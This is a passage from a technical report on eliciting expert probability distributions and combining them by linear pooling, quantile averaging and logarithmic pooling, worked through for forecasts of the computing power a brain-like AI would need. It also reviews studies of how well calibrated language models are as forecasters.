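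Asking the forecaster where the skew comes from can also help. If it comes from doubt about how detailed the brain model must be, a mixture of two curves would match the forecaster's view better than any single-peaked curve. Penn's software does not fit mixtures, but it accepts uneven percentiles and searches a chosen family, such as the log-normal, for the closest curve.

### Whether the format changes the answer

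If forecasters had a finished distribution in mind, every question format would produce the same curve. Grigore, Peters and colleagues (2016) tested this on doctors in *A comparison of two methods for expert elicitation in health technology assessments*. One prostate cancer drug can briefly raise testosterone, which sometimes leads to compression of the spinal cord. For an economic model of prostate cancer treatment, the researchers needed the share of patients with this compression who become paraplegic. No usable data existed, and the original model had treated every share from 0 to 100% as equally likely.

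Grigore and colleagues invited 27 urologists and oncologists. Ten agreed, seven gave an interview and six completed the task. Each expert answered in two formats, in random order. One was the roulette method, with 20 crosses in place of chips. The other was a hybrid method. Experts first gave the lowest, highest and most likely values, then a formula divided that range into four intervals, and the experts gave a probability for each.

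When the researchers averaged the six experts' distributions with equal weights, the mean share was 10% from the crosses and 14% from the hybrid, and the crosses gave a slightly narrower distribution. The six rated the crosses a little easier to use (a median of 4 out of 5, against 3.5) but the hybrid a little more faithful to their beliefs (4.5 against 4). The seventh expert gave up on the crosses, saying "It can't be done with 20 crosses!" Five of the seven would choose the hybrid next time.

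The difference in means did not affect the decision, because the treatment cost over £160,000 per year of healthy life in every version, far above the usual British limit of £20,000 to £30,000. Six experts are too few to show that one format generally gives higher answers, and nobody can tell which format was more accurate without knowing the true share. Both formats greatly reduced the uncertainty in the economic model, but the model started from complete ignorance, so almost any opinion, even an overconfident one, would have done the same.

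A survey of AI researchers in 2016 found a more consistent effect of wording. Some questions asked for the probability that AI would reach a milestone by a given year, and others asked for the year by which the probability would reach a given level. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* reports that both the researchers and workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, gave later distributions when the question specified the year. AI Impacts describes the evidence as modest and does not know which wording gives more reliable answers.

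Both wordings elicit points on the same cumulative curve, so the gap between the answers suggests that people partly construct their distribution while answering. The values named in the question may influence those answers. Falconer and colleagues list a related bias, in which people spread probability too evenly over the categories the interviewer offers. For computing power, an interviewer could ask either how likely 10^15 FLOP/s is to be enough or what figure has a 50% chance of being enough. If the gap carried over, the first wording would produce higher estimates of the computing power required, but AI Impacts had not seen the gap outside forecasts of dates. An interviewer can guard against it by asking both ways and showing the forecaster any mismatch.

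### Overconfidence and anchoring

The best-known fault in elicited distributions is that they are too narrow. Falconer and colleagues report that when researchers asked experts for 95% ranges, as few as 65% of the ranges contained the true value.

If stated 95% ranges contain the truth only 65% of the time, and if errors follow a bell curve and the ranges are centred correctly, then the ranges extend 0.93 SDs either side of the centre instead of 1.96. The stated SD would have to be about 2.1 times larger. For forecaster A, whose SD is 1, this correction raises the chance that the requirement exceeds 10^19 from about three in a million to about 1.6%. For forecaster B, it gives an SD of more than six orders of magnitude, which seems implausible. So an analyst can't expect good results from widening everybody's distribution by the same factor.

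Anchoring makes the problem worse. Forecasters can anchor on their own best guess as well as on someone else's number. Someone who first settles on 10^15 and then works outwards tends to stop too soon, which makes the range too narrow.

The usual remedy for anchoring is to ask for the extremes before the median. The interviewer asks for a figure so low that the forecaster would be astonished if it were enough, then for one so high that the forecaster would be astonished if it were not enough. The extremes can still become anchors themselves, as can the edges of the bins in the roulette method.

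The interviewer can then ask forecasters to imagine that the true figure has turned out to be above their upper limit, and to explain how that could have happened. Forecaster A's 95% quantile is about 10^16.1 FLOP/s. One easy explanation for a higher requirement is that learning depends on slow chemistry inside each cell, which a simple model of spikes leaves out. A forecaster who easily finds such an explanation should probably raise the limit.

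The third standard remedy is feedback, which in its simplest form means showing forecasters what their answers imply and letting them revise. Grigore and colleagues did this after every question and warned their experts about common biases beforehand. None of the six experts changed anything after seeing the fitted curves, which could mean the curves were right or, as Kantor suggests, that the experts wanted to move on.

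A more demanding kind of feedback compares a forecaster's past ranges with the true values. Forecasters can learn from the comparison, or an analyst can use it to correct their new answers statistically. Falconer and colleagues call the statistical correction promising, but they note that it requires a record of past estimates, and they doubt that any method can remove these biases completely. Nobody has a record of estimating the computing needs of working brain models, so the analyst would have to use other questions and hope that the forecaster's habits carry over.

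### Which interval to ask for

Interviewers usually ask for wide intervals. One survey of chief financial officers, for example, asked for a low growth figure with a one-in-ten chance that actual growth would be lower, and a high figure with a one-in-ten chance that it would be higher, which makes an 80% interval. Song and colleagues ask whether a wide interval is the best choice for combining several experts' answers into a single figure.

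Song and colleagues consider a quantity between 0 and 1. Each of n experts has some private information and truthfully reports a central interval with coverage α, meaning that the expert gives probability α to the values inside it. An analyst sees only the intervals and has to make one point forecast, with a penalty equal to the squared error. The analyst's regret is the extra expected penalty compared with an ideal forecaster who has all the experts' information and knows how it fits together. The aim is to minimize the worst-case regret. An analyst who ignores the experts and always guesses 0.5 has a worst-case regret of 0.25.

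Without further assumptions, nothing beats that constant guess. Suppose two experts each see one coin toss, and the quantity is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. Neither expert alone learns anything useful, so each reports the whole range from 0 to 1, but together they know the answer exactly. Song and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming "weak substitutes", which means that adding a piece of information to a larger collection never reduces the expected error by more than adding it to a smaller one.

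With this assumption, the intervals can help only if they are narrow enough. If their coverage α is 1/√n or more, no rule improves on the constant guess in the worst case. This threshold is 71% for two experts, 50% for four and 20% for twenty-five, so an 80% interval is too wide for any panel. Below the threshold, the best rule averages the midpoints of the intervals and, for all but the smallest panels, pulls the result towards 0.5. The best coverage satisfies nα²(3 + 2α) = 1, which gives about 37% for two experts and 17% for ten. The worst-case regret falls to about 0.15 with two experts but only to 0.24 with ten. If experts report medians instead, the best rule gives their average a weight of 1/n, and ten experts lower the regret by 0.0025.

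Yes-or-no quantities, coded as 0 or 1, show why the width of the interval matters. An expert who gives the value 1 any probability between 10% and 90% has to report the whole range from 0 to 1 as an 80% interval, so the analyst can't tell an expert at 20% from an expert at 80%. If the interval is very narrow, experts at 60% and 99% both report 1, so the analyst can't tell them apart either.

These results do not carry over directly to computing power, which has no known upper limit. Without one, there is no midpoint to guess or to pull the average towards, and the squared error of any constant guess can be arbitrarily large. An analyst could use logarithms and set limits, but the "safe" guess would then depend on the limits chosen. With limits of 10^12 and 10^28 FLOP/s, it would be 10^20, and lowering the upper limit to 10^22 would move it to 10^17.

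Song and colleagues also want a single figure, and their rule uses only the midpoint of each interval. Someone who wants the whole distribution needs to know how far out the experts place their 10% and 90% quantiles. The worst cases in the proof also involve yes-or-no quantities, for which a wide interval gives the least information. When a distribution is smooth, the ends of an 80% interval move whenever it shifts. Song and colleagues have not tested their rules on real forecasts, so their result is no reason to stop asking for wide intervals on questions like this one.

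### Language models as forecasters

Interviewing experts is slow. In a study by Grigore and colleagues, the median time from invitation to interview was 98 days, and the interviews lasted 28 minutes on average. Language models can produce distributions in seconds, and since 2025 researchers have tested how good those distributions are.

FermiEval, from *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025), is the test most like estimating the computing power needed for brain-like AI. Its questions, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania (10^13), come from a school science competition and have answers that are powers of ten. The models' 99% ranges contained the answer only about 65% of the time. Asking for a higher confidence level barely helped. GPT-4o-mini's 90% ranges contained the answer 63% of the time, and its 99% ranges 64% of the time. Epstein and colleagues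 suggest that a model reasons from part of its distribution, with the tails cut off, as if that part were the whole.

Format also matters for language models. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, so a researcher can read the probabilities of different exponents directly instead of asking for a range. When ranges were built this way from GPT-4o-mini, the 90% ranges contained the true value 85% of the time, and the 99% ranges contained it 90% of the time.

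Epstein and colleagues tested only small, cheap models, but larger ones have also done badly. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models 400 questions about population statistics, such as the share of Germans who are extremely conscientious. The models' 95% ranges contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings, and giving models more time to reason did not consistently improve the results. In *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (2025), models were often too confident even though they were prompted to check and reflect on their choices.

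*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) found a smaller gap on 1,000 questions about future news events. The best of eleven models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 79% coverage with its 90% ranges. Telling GPT-5.4 to give a 90% range, instead of leaving the level open, raised its coverage from 68% to 75%. Coverage was above 80% for most models when the answer was between 1 and 10, but below 65% for most when the answer was over 100,000.

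Vivalt (2026), *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, reports the most recent and most encouraging result. It gave models the registered plans of economics studies and asked for percentiles of the results, using only findings released after each model's training data ended. About 80% of the results fell within the models' 80% ranges, and the ranges were wider for harder questions. The models included GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5, which are much newer than those in the other tests, and this probably explains part of the improvement. The task was also easier in some ways. The models had a detailed description of each study, and most effects in economics are small, so the right scale was clear, whereas the scale of the computing power needed for a brain model is unknown.

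Language models can also be underconfident. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models assigned an 80.5% chance to their answers being within 20 years of the correct one, but 92% were that close. Their confidence did not rise enough to account for such a wide margin. Widening every range from a language model would make underconfident answers like these worse.

Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, tested whether a model's repeated answers to the same question can be treated as a panel. They used statistical estimates, such as how strongly each feature of a house affects its price. Errors were highly correlated (0.92 to 0.99) across repeated answers, reworded prompts and models from two companies, and averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than using one. For the computing power needed for brain-like AI, errors would probably be even more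 correlated, because the models were all trained on the same few published estimates.

Giving a model different roles to play adds only a little variety to its answers. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) repeated earlier studies of human experts using panels of five simulated experts. In a study of ransomware, answers differed on average by 2.4 percentage points between roles on the same model and by 4.8 points between models given the same role. They conclude that the spread within a panel shows where uncertainty is greatest but not how great it is.

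Lorenz and Fritz also repeated a study in which specialists gave 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for the sea-level rise caused by melting ice sheets. For 2050, under strong warming, both models' medians were about 65 millimetres, roughly half the specialists' median of 120. For 2300, one model's median was 2.6 times the other's. Nobody knows yet whether the specialists or the models are closer to the truth. The models disagreed most on the long-range questions, where a quick substitute for experts would be most useful.

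Researchers can easily repeat an interview with a model and change only one thing. In the ransomware study, the simulated experts' estimates of ransom payments were far below the human experts' estimates. Their written reasoning showed that most had multiplied the average payment by the chance that a victim pays, although the question was about payments actually made. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. Human experts could misread a question in the same way, and calling them all back would take months.

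Epstein and colleagues and Hobor and colleagues corrected most of the overconfidence with conformal prediction. This method takes questions with known answers, measures how far the truth falls outside the model's ranges, and widens new ranges enough to reach the target coverage. That coverage is guaranteed only if the new questions are like the old ones. This is easy to arrange for school science questions, but there is no set of solved questions about the computing power of working brain models.

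## Combining by averaging the forecasters' probabilities

Interviews with several forecasters usually produce different distributions, and a funder deciding whether to buy a computer needs one. The simplest way to merge them is to average the probabilities. Forecaster A gives almost no chance that a brain model needs more than 10^20 FLOP/s and forecaster B gives a 41% chance, so the average is about 20%. Averaging this way for every possible value produces a distribution that statisticians call the linear pool.

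For n forecasters with cumulative curves F₁ to Fₙ, and weights w₁ to wₙ that are not negative and add up to one, the pooled curve is

F(y) = w₁F₁(y) + w₂F₂(y) + … + wₙFₙ(y).

Averaging the forecasters' density curves gives the same result as averaging their probabilities. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, trace the method to a 1961 paper by the statistician Mervyn Stone, or even to Laplace. According to Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, the US Survey of Professional Forecasters publishes equally weighted averages of this kind for inflation and economic growth. They report that equal weights are often hard to improve on, partly because estimating better weights from limited data introduces errors.

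### Pooling forecasters A and B

With equal weights, each entry in the pool's column is the average of the entries for A and B.

| Chance that the requirement is at or below | A | B | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 7% | 2% | 4% |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 69% | 8% | 38% |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 99% | 22% | 61% |
| 10^21 FLOP/s | over 99.99% | 71% | 86% |

The pool's mean on the log10 scale is the average of the two means, (14.5 + 19.3)/2 = 16.9. Its variance has two parts, the average of the forecasters' variances and the variance of their means around 16.9:

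variance = (1² + 3²)/2 + (2.4² + 2.4²)/2 = 5 + 5.76 = 10.76.

The SD is the square root of the variance, about 3.28. More than half of the variance comes from the disagreement between A and B, and the rest comes from the uncertainty each of them stated.

The pool's median is 10^15.7 FLOP/s, more than an order of magnitude below 10^16.9, because A is much more certain than B. Nearly all of A's half of the probability lies within two orders of magnitude of 10^14.5, while B's half is spread over more than ten. Most of A's half and a little of B's therefore fall below 10^15.7, and together they make up 50%. On the log scale, that point is 1.2 of A's SDs above A's mean and 1.2 of B's SDs below B's mean, so the part of A's probability above it exactly equals the part of B's below it. Unlike the median, the mean depends on how far away the values are, so B's upper half pulls it up.

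The density curve has a tall, narrow peak near 10^14.5 and a low, broad hump near 10^19.3. The 10% quantile is about 10^13.6 and the 90% quantile is about 10^21.8. The central 80% range therefore covers a factor of nearly 200 million, which is wider than B's range.

### Arguments for averaging probabilities

The formula is exactly right if one of the two forecasters has the correct distribution and each is equally likely to be the one who does. The chance of any event is then half of A's probability plus half of B's. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, similarly describe the linear pool as treating each forecast as an alternative possible future. They studied epidemic models, whose forecasts planners often have to combine before any data can show which method works best. They argue that the choice of method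 should then depend on why the forecasts disagree. The combined forecast should keep disagreement that reflects real uncertainty about the world, but if the disagreement is only noise around a shared view, averaging the forecasters' values at each percentile removes it.

The disagreement between A and B seems to reflect real uncertainty, mostly about how much detail a brain model needs. If so, the true value probably lies near the centre of one forecaster's distribution or the other's, and a single peak halfway between them would misrepresent both views. The pool's two humps also show the funder that the forecasters disagree, which a single peak would hide.

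Another advantage of averaging is that the pooled probability of an event depends only on the probabilities the forecasters gave that event. A funder who only cares whether 10^20 FLOP/s is enough can ask that one question and average the answers. Nobody can shift the result by adding or removing other questions. Dietrich and List call this property eventwise independence. They cite a theorem from the early 1980s showing that, with more than two possible outcomes, linear pools are the only rules that have this property and also leave a distribution unchanged when all the forecasters agree on it.

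Averaging probabilities gives the same result whether forecasters work in FLOP/s or in logarithms. "More than 10^20 FLOP/s" and "a base-10 logarithm above 20" describe the same event, so if the pool gives it a 20% chance on one scale, it does so on the other. Methods that average values instead of probabilities can give different answers on the two scales.

*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2024) also proves that the pool's penalty is never higher than the forecasters' average penalty under a large family of scoring rules, which are formulas that penalize a forecast according to what happens. One such rule is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If a brain model does need more than 10^20 FLOP/s, A's penalty is 1.00 and B's is 0.35, an average of about 0.68, while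 the pool's is 0.63. If it does not, A's penalty is 0 and B's is 0.17, an average of 0.08, while the pool's is 0.04. The pool's penalty is about 0.04 below the average in both cases, and this gain measures how much the forecasters disagree.

The same result holds for the continuous ranked probability score, a standard measure for whole distributions that adds up such squared errors over every possible threshold. Krüger also shows that, under these rules, the linear pool is the distribution with the smallest average distance from the individual forecasts. But the pool is only guaranteed to do at least as well as the average forecaster. If A is right, A's own forecast will do better than the pool, and a user who knew that could use A's forecast alone.

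### What eventwise independence costs

Averaging event by event can also discard information. In *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman (2024) imagines a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, sees nothing, and divides nearly all the probability equally between the other two. A second expert does the same after looking under the second bed. Together they have almost proved that the monster is under the third bed, but the linear pool gives that bed a probability of just under 50%, because each expert did.

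The same thing could happen with computing power. A gives a probability of about three in a million to a requirement above 10^19 FLOP/s, but the pool gives 27%, because it always includes half of B's probability. The pool wastes A's evidence if A has strong evidence against such high values, but it is a useful safeguard if A has merely failed to imagine them. An interviewer has to ask A for reasons, since the probabilities alone don't show which is true.

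Dietrich and List conclude that linear pooling is justified as a fair way to represent a group's opinions but not as a way to use all the group's evidence. They also point out that each forecaster's weight must be the same for every event, or the pooled probabilities may not add up. A panel therefore can't give a neuroscientist extra weight on questions about cells and an engineer extra weight on those about chips within the same pool.

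Averaging can also create a correlation that none of the forecasters stated. Suppose an optimist gives a 90% chance that hardware will be sufficient by some year and a 90% chance that knowledge of the brain will be, a pessimist gives each 10%, and both treat the two conditions as independent. The optimist then gives an 81% chance that both conditions hold and the pessimist gives 1%, so the average is 41%. The average for each condition alone is 50%, which would imply only a 25% chance of both if they were independent. Dietrich and List mention this loss of independence as an objection, although they doubt that a pool should always preserve independence. The correlation makes sense in this example, because evidence that the optimist was right about hardware is also some evidence that the optimist is right about knowledge of the brain.

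### Why a pool of good forecasts is too wide

The main statistical objection to the linear pool is that averaging calibrated forecasts that sometimes differ produces a forecast that is not calibrated. Hora proved this for two forecasts in 2004. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, extended the result to any number of forecasts and proved that the pool is too wide.

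Their proof uses the percentile at which the true value falls in each forecast. For a calibrated forecaster, the true value falls below the 10% quantile a tenth of the time, between the 10% and 20% quantiles another tenth, and so on. Over many questions, the percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/12, or about 0.083. In the linear pool, the percentile of the true value is the weighted average of the forecasters' percentiles, and this average varies less than the individual percentiles unless they are perfectly correlated. With two forecasters, equal weights and a correlation of 0.5 between their percentiles, the variance falls by a quarter, to about 0.063. True values then fall near the middle of the pool too often and in its tails too rarely, so the pool is too wide.

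Calibrated forecasters who disagree must be using different information, and a forecaster who had all of it could give a narrower distribution than any of them. The linear pool instead widens the distribution, because it adds their disagreement to the variance. Krüger finds that the resulting underconfidence is twice the average disagreement, because disagreement raises the error that the pooled distribution implies and lowers the actual error by the same amount.

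Gneiting and Ranjan demonstrated the effect in a simulation with three calibrated forecasters. The quantity was a sum of five random terms. All three forecasters knew one term, each also knew one that the others did not, and nobody knew the fifth. The forecasters' SDs were between 1.73 and 1.79, while the pool's SD was typically 1.94. Someone with all the forecasters' information would have had an SD of 1. The pool scored better than any single forecaster on 500 new cases because its centre was more accurate, but it would have scored even better if it had been narrower.

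### Three repairs

The spread-adjusted linear pool narrows each forecast around its own median before averaging. If forecaster i has median μᵢ, the adjusted pool is

G(y) = Σ wᵢ Fᵢ(μᵢ + (y − μᵢ)/c),

where c is a positive number that multiplies every forecaster's spread. Setting c to 1 gives the ordinary pool, and calibrated forecasters need a value below 1. Gneiting and Ranjan's simulation gave a best value of 0.78.

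Setting c to 0.8 reduces A's and B's SDs to 0.8 and 2.4. It doesn't change the distance between their centres, so the pool's SD falls only from 3.28 to 2.99, and the chance of needing more than 10^20 FLOP/s falls only from 20% to 19%. Even if c were almost zero, the pool would still have an SD of 2.4, because it would consist of two spikes 4.8 orders of magnitude apart.

The beta-transformed linear pool leaves the individual forecasts alone and reshapes the pooled curve. It puts each pooled cumulative probability through another function:

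G(y) = B(w₁F₁(y) + … + wₙFₙ(y)),

where B is the cumulative curve of a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. Two parameters, α and β, set its shape. If both are 1, nothing changes. If both are equal and above 1, probability moves from the tails towards the median. With both at 1.5, close to the values that Gneiting and Ranjan obtained in the simulation, the median for A and B stays at 10^15.7, but the 90% quantile falls from 10^21.8 to 10^20.8 and the chance of needing more than 10^20 falls to about 15%. This method can correct any amount of excess width, which the spread-adjusted pool cannot always do.

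Both adjustments improved on the linear pool for weather forecasts. Gneiting and Ranjan combined eight forecasts of the daily maximum temperature at Seattle-Tacoma Airport, using 500 days to set the parameters and 559 later days to test them. They scored each forecast by the average logarithm of the probability density it gave to the actual temperature, so higher scores are better. The best single forecast scored −2.04, the linear pool −2.01, and both adjusted pools −1.96. The linear pool was only slightly too wide for daily returns of the S&P 500 share index, and there the adjusted pools scored 3.470 and the linear pool 3.469.

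The corrections can also go out of date. Wu and Griffin (2026), in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, point out that a beta curve fitted once corrects the average error over the whole period, so it is wrong whenever the current error differs from that average. It also can't correct a pool whose errors have several peaks. Wu and Griffin use a more flexible curve and update it after each outcome. For forecasts of exchange rates and US inflation, this generally improved calibration, and accuracy improved most where the original forecasts had been badly calibrated.

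All of these corrections need a record of past forecasts and outcomes, and no such record exists for working brain models. An analyst can use the third repair, trimming, without one. In exterior trimming, the analyst sorts the forecasters' cumulative probabilities at each value, discards the highest and lowest, and averages the rest. Howerton and colleagues recommend it when the forecasts' centres are widely scattered and the pool is too wide. Interior trimming discards the middle probabilities instead and makes the pool wider, which helps when forecasters are overconfident and their forecasts are close together.

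Exterior trimming needs at least three forecasters, so we add Carlsmith's distribution to those of A and B. The cumulative probabilities at 10^21 FLOP/s are over 99.99% for A, 71% for B and 95% for Carlsmith. Trimming leaves only Carlsmith's 95%, so the chance of needing more than 10^21 FLOP/s is 5%, compared with 11% in an untrimmed pool of the three. This removes B's warning about very high requirements because nobody else shared it. That is reasonable if B is careless, but on a question this uncertain, B may be the only forecaster who has noticed a real possibility.

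### When the extra width helps

Defenders of the linear pool reply that the theorem assumes calibrated forecasters, while real experts are usually overconfident. If the experts' distributions are too narrow, a method that widens them may bring the pool closer to the right width. Gneiting and Ranjan agree that this widening helps explain why linear pools have done so well in practice, and they say the unadjusted pool can be useful when experts are overconfident or data are scarce.

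Wang and colleagues report research that identifies three factors affecting whether the pool is too narrow or too wide: the number of forecasters, how overconfident they are, and how far apart the centres of their distributions are. If overconfident forecasters mostly agree, the pool can still be overconfident.

Averaging the probabilities of overconfident forecasters can produce a pooled distribution that is too wide or too narrow, depending on how correlated their errors are. Suppose two forecasters each state a standard deviation (SD) of 1, but their actual errors have an SD of 2.1, roughly the worst overconfidence that Falconer and colleagues report for experts. If their errors are uncorrelated, the pool's typical SD is about 1.8 and its error has an SD of about 1.5, so the pool is somewhat too wide. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the pool's typical SD is about 1.4 and its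 error has an SD of about 1.9, so the pool is too narrow, though less so than either forecaster's own distribution. The two SDs match at a correlation of about 0.23. Forecasters who have all read the same few estimates of the brain's computing power probably make errors more correlated than that, in which case their pool would need to be widened.

A and B are a different case, because they disagree too much for both to be calibrated. Their stated variances are 1 and 9, so if both were calibrated, their squared errors would average 5 over many similar questions. But their centres are 4.8 orders of magnitude apart, so wherever the truth lies, the average of their two squared errors is at least 5.76, which it reaches when the truth is halfway between them. If they regularly disagreed this much, at least one would have to be overconfident, so the theorem about calibrated forecasters is no reason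 to narrow their pool.

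## Combining by averaging quantiles or multiplying densities

The linear pool fixes a value, such as 10^20 FLOP/s, and averages the probabilities that forecasters give for it. Quantile averaging fixes a percentile and averages the values that forecasters place there. The logarithmic pool multiplies the forecasters' density curves. For forecasters A and B, the last two rules produce narrower distributions than the linear pool, and all three give very different probabilities that a brain model would need more than 10^20 FLOP/s.

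### Averaging quantiles

Forecaster A's median is 10^14.5 FLOP/s and forecaster B's is 10^19.3. On the logarithmic scale, the point halfway between them is 10^16.9, which becomes the combined median. The 10% quantiles, 10^13.2 and 10^15.5, average to about 10^14.3, and the 90% quantiles, 10^15.8 and 10^23.1, average to about 10^19.5. Repeating this at every percentile gives a whole distribution. With weights w₁ to wₙ that add up to one, the combined value at cumulative probability p is

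Q(p) = w₁Q₁(p) + … + wₙQₙ(p),

where Qᵢ(p) is the value below which forecaster i puts probability p.

Fakoor, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression*, trace quantile averaging to 1912 work by a biologist named Vincent and report that simple versions of it have won several forecasting competitions. The method is also convenient when forecasters report only their 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, because the analyst can average those figures directly, while the linear pool requires first fitting a full curve for each forecaster.

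Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013) made the modern case for averaging quantiles in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, showing that the quantile average has the same mean as the linear pool but a lower variance. For A and B, both means are 16.9 on the log10 scale, but the variance is 4 for the quantile average and 10.76 for the linear pool. The variances differ because only the linear pool includes the distance between the two centres as uncertainty.

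Quantile averaging also preserves shape when all the forecasts belong to one location-scale family, a set of distributions that differ only in their centre and width. Bell curves are one such family. Averaging their quantiles gives another bell curve, whose mean and SD are the averages of theirs. A and B therefore combine into a log-normal with a log10 mean of 16.9 and an SD of (1 + 3)/2 = 2, which gives a 6% chance of needing more than 10^20 FLOP/s. As a check, A's 94% quantile is about 10^16 and B's is about 10^24, and the halfway point on a log scale is 10^20.

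The narrower result is an advantage when the forecasters are calibrated, because a linear pool of calibrated forecasts is too wide. Lichtendahl and colleagues compared the two rules on growth and inflation forecasts from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, and report that the quantile average did better both when the linear pool was underconfident and when it was overconfident. Taylor and Meng (2023) show in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* that, under the continuous ranked probability score, the quantile average never does worse than the forecasters' average score. The linear pool has the same guarantee.

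### The choice of scale

Averaging quantiles in FLOP/s gives a different answer from averaging their logarithms. The two medians are about 3×10^14 and 2×10^19 FLOP/s. Their average is about 10^19, more than a hundred times the 10^16.9 that comes from averaging their logarithms.

If we average the quantiles in FLOP/s rather than averaging their logarithms, A hardly affects the result. B's value is larger than A's at every percentile above the first, usually by a factor of thousands or more, so the average is close to half of B's value. The combined distribution gives a 37% chance of needing more than 10^20 FLOP/s, compared with 41% for B alone and 6% from averaging logarithms.

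Averaging logarithms is the same as taking the geometric mean of the values, which differs little from the ordinary mean when forecasters roughly agree. *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* (Shandross, Howerton and colleagues, 2026) describes software that offers the geometric mean. In its example, which combines three forecasts of influenza hospitalizations in Massachusetts, the two means were similar.

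Averaging logarithms is the better choice for computing power if the errors are mostly multiplicative, because a tenfold overestimate then cancels a tenfold underestimate. But the analyst has to justify that choice. The theorem about equal means applies only on the scale used for averaging.

### Multiplying densities

The logarithmic pool raises each forecaster's density to the power of that forecaster's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales the product so that the total probability is one:

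f(y) = c × f₁(y)^w₁ × … × fₙ(y)^wₙ,

where c is the rescaling constant and the weights add up to one. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) attributes the rule to Peter Hammond. With two forecasters and equal weights, it takes the square root of the product of their densities at each value.

For bell curves, the result is again a bell curve. Its precision (one divided by the variance) is the weighted average of the forecasters' precisions. A's precision is 1 and B's is 1/9, so the average is 0.556 and the SD is 1.34. The forecasters' means count in proportion to their precisions, which gives A nine times B's influence:

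mean = 0.9 × 14.5 + 0.1 × 19.3 = 14.98.

The chance of needing more than 10^20 FLOP/s is then about 0.01%. The pool gives the same answer in plain FLOP/s, because changing the scale multiplies every forecaster's density by the same factor.

The main theoretical argument for the rule is that it fits with Bayesian updating, the standard way of revising probabilities when evidence arrives. Suppose somebody builds a working brain model that runs on 10^17 FLOP/s, so A and B both rule out any higher requirement. The analyst can combine their forecasts and then update the result, or combine them after each forecaster has updated. The linear pool gives a 63% probability that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough if the analyst combines first, and 52% if the forecasters update first. The logarithmic pool gives 54% either way.

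Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity. It holds for any evidence, as long as the forecasters agree on how likely that evidence would be under each possible value. *LLM-Prior* (2025), a proposal for combining starting distributions from language models, gives this property as a reason to prefer the logarithmic pool. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) cites a proof that the logarithmic pool is the only rule with this property among those that calculate the combined density at each value from the forecasters' densities at that value.

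A supporter of the linear pool can reply that 63% is the right answer. A gave a 99% chance that 10^17 would be enough and B gave 22%, so the news is evidence that A is the better forecaster. Pooling before updating takes account of this by raising A's weight from 50% to 82%, while updating first and then weighting the two equally ignores it.

A second argument for the logarithmic pool concerns evidence that only some forecasters have. For a yes-or-no question, the rule averages the forecasters' log odds, where the odds are the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) interprets this as averaging their evidence. In its example, one forecaster says 0.1% and another says 50%, and their logarithmic pool is about 3%. Their linear pool would be 25%. If the second forecaster says 50% because they have no evidence, 3% seems to reflect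 the pair's combined knowledge better.

The logarithmic pool also does well on Neyman's puzzle about the monster under the bed, where the linear pool wasted the experts' evidence. If each expert gives a one-in-a-million chance that the monster is under the bed they checked, the logarithmic pool gives the third bed a 99.7% chance.

The weights add up to one because forecasters usually share some of their evidence, and multiplying their densities without weights would count that shared evidence twice. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* recommends the logarithmic pool when the experts' data sets are distinct. But if A and B had completely separate evidence and started with no view of their own, the analyst should multiply their densities without taking roots. That would reduce the SD from 1.34 to 0.95.

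### The near-veto

Multiplying densities lets any forecaster rule out a value by giving it zero density, whatever the others think. If two forecasters' ranges do not overlap, the product is zero everywhere and cannot be rescaled into a proper distribution. *Combining probability distributions* (2015) notes that the rule works only when this rescaling is possible.

A gives a chance of only about two in a hundred million to needing more than 10^20 FLOP/s, which makes the combined probability very small even though B gives 41%. But Kurzweil never judged that tail, and correcting for typical expert overconfidence would multiply A's SD by about 2.1. The next table shows how this correction affects each rule's estimate.

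| Chance of needing more than 10^20 FLOP/s | A's SD is 1 | A's SD is 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 20% | 21% |
| Quantile average (logarithms) | 6% | 11% |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.01% | 5% |

The logarithmic pool's figure rises more than 500-fold. The rule depends on the forecasters' far tails, which are the least reliable part of an elicited distribution.

The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues against averaging log odds, using an example in which two experts give an event probabilities of 10% and 1%. Averaging log odds gives 3.2%, and averaging probabilities gives 5.5%. The post argues for 5.5% for someone who knows nothing about the subject and cannot tell which expert to trust.

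The pooled probability of an event can also depend on how the analyst frames the question. If A and B give only their probabilities that 10^17 FLOP/s is enough, the logarithmic pool gives a 13% chance that it is not, compared with 7% if their full distributions are pooled. The linear pool gives 39% in both cases.

Choosing unequal weights does not easily solve the veto problem. For example, *Combining probability distributions* examines picking the weights that make the pooled distribution as uncertain as possible. For A and B, this would give all the weight to B and ignore A.

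### The belief behind each rule

| | Linear pool | Quantile average (logarithms) | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 10^15.7 | 10^16.9 | 10^15.0 |
| SD, in orders of magnitude | 3.28 | 2 | 1.34 |
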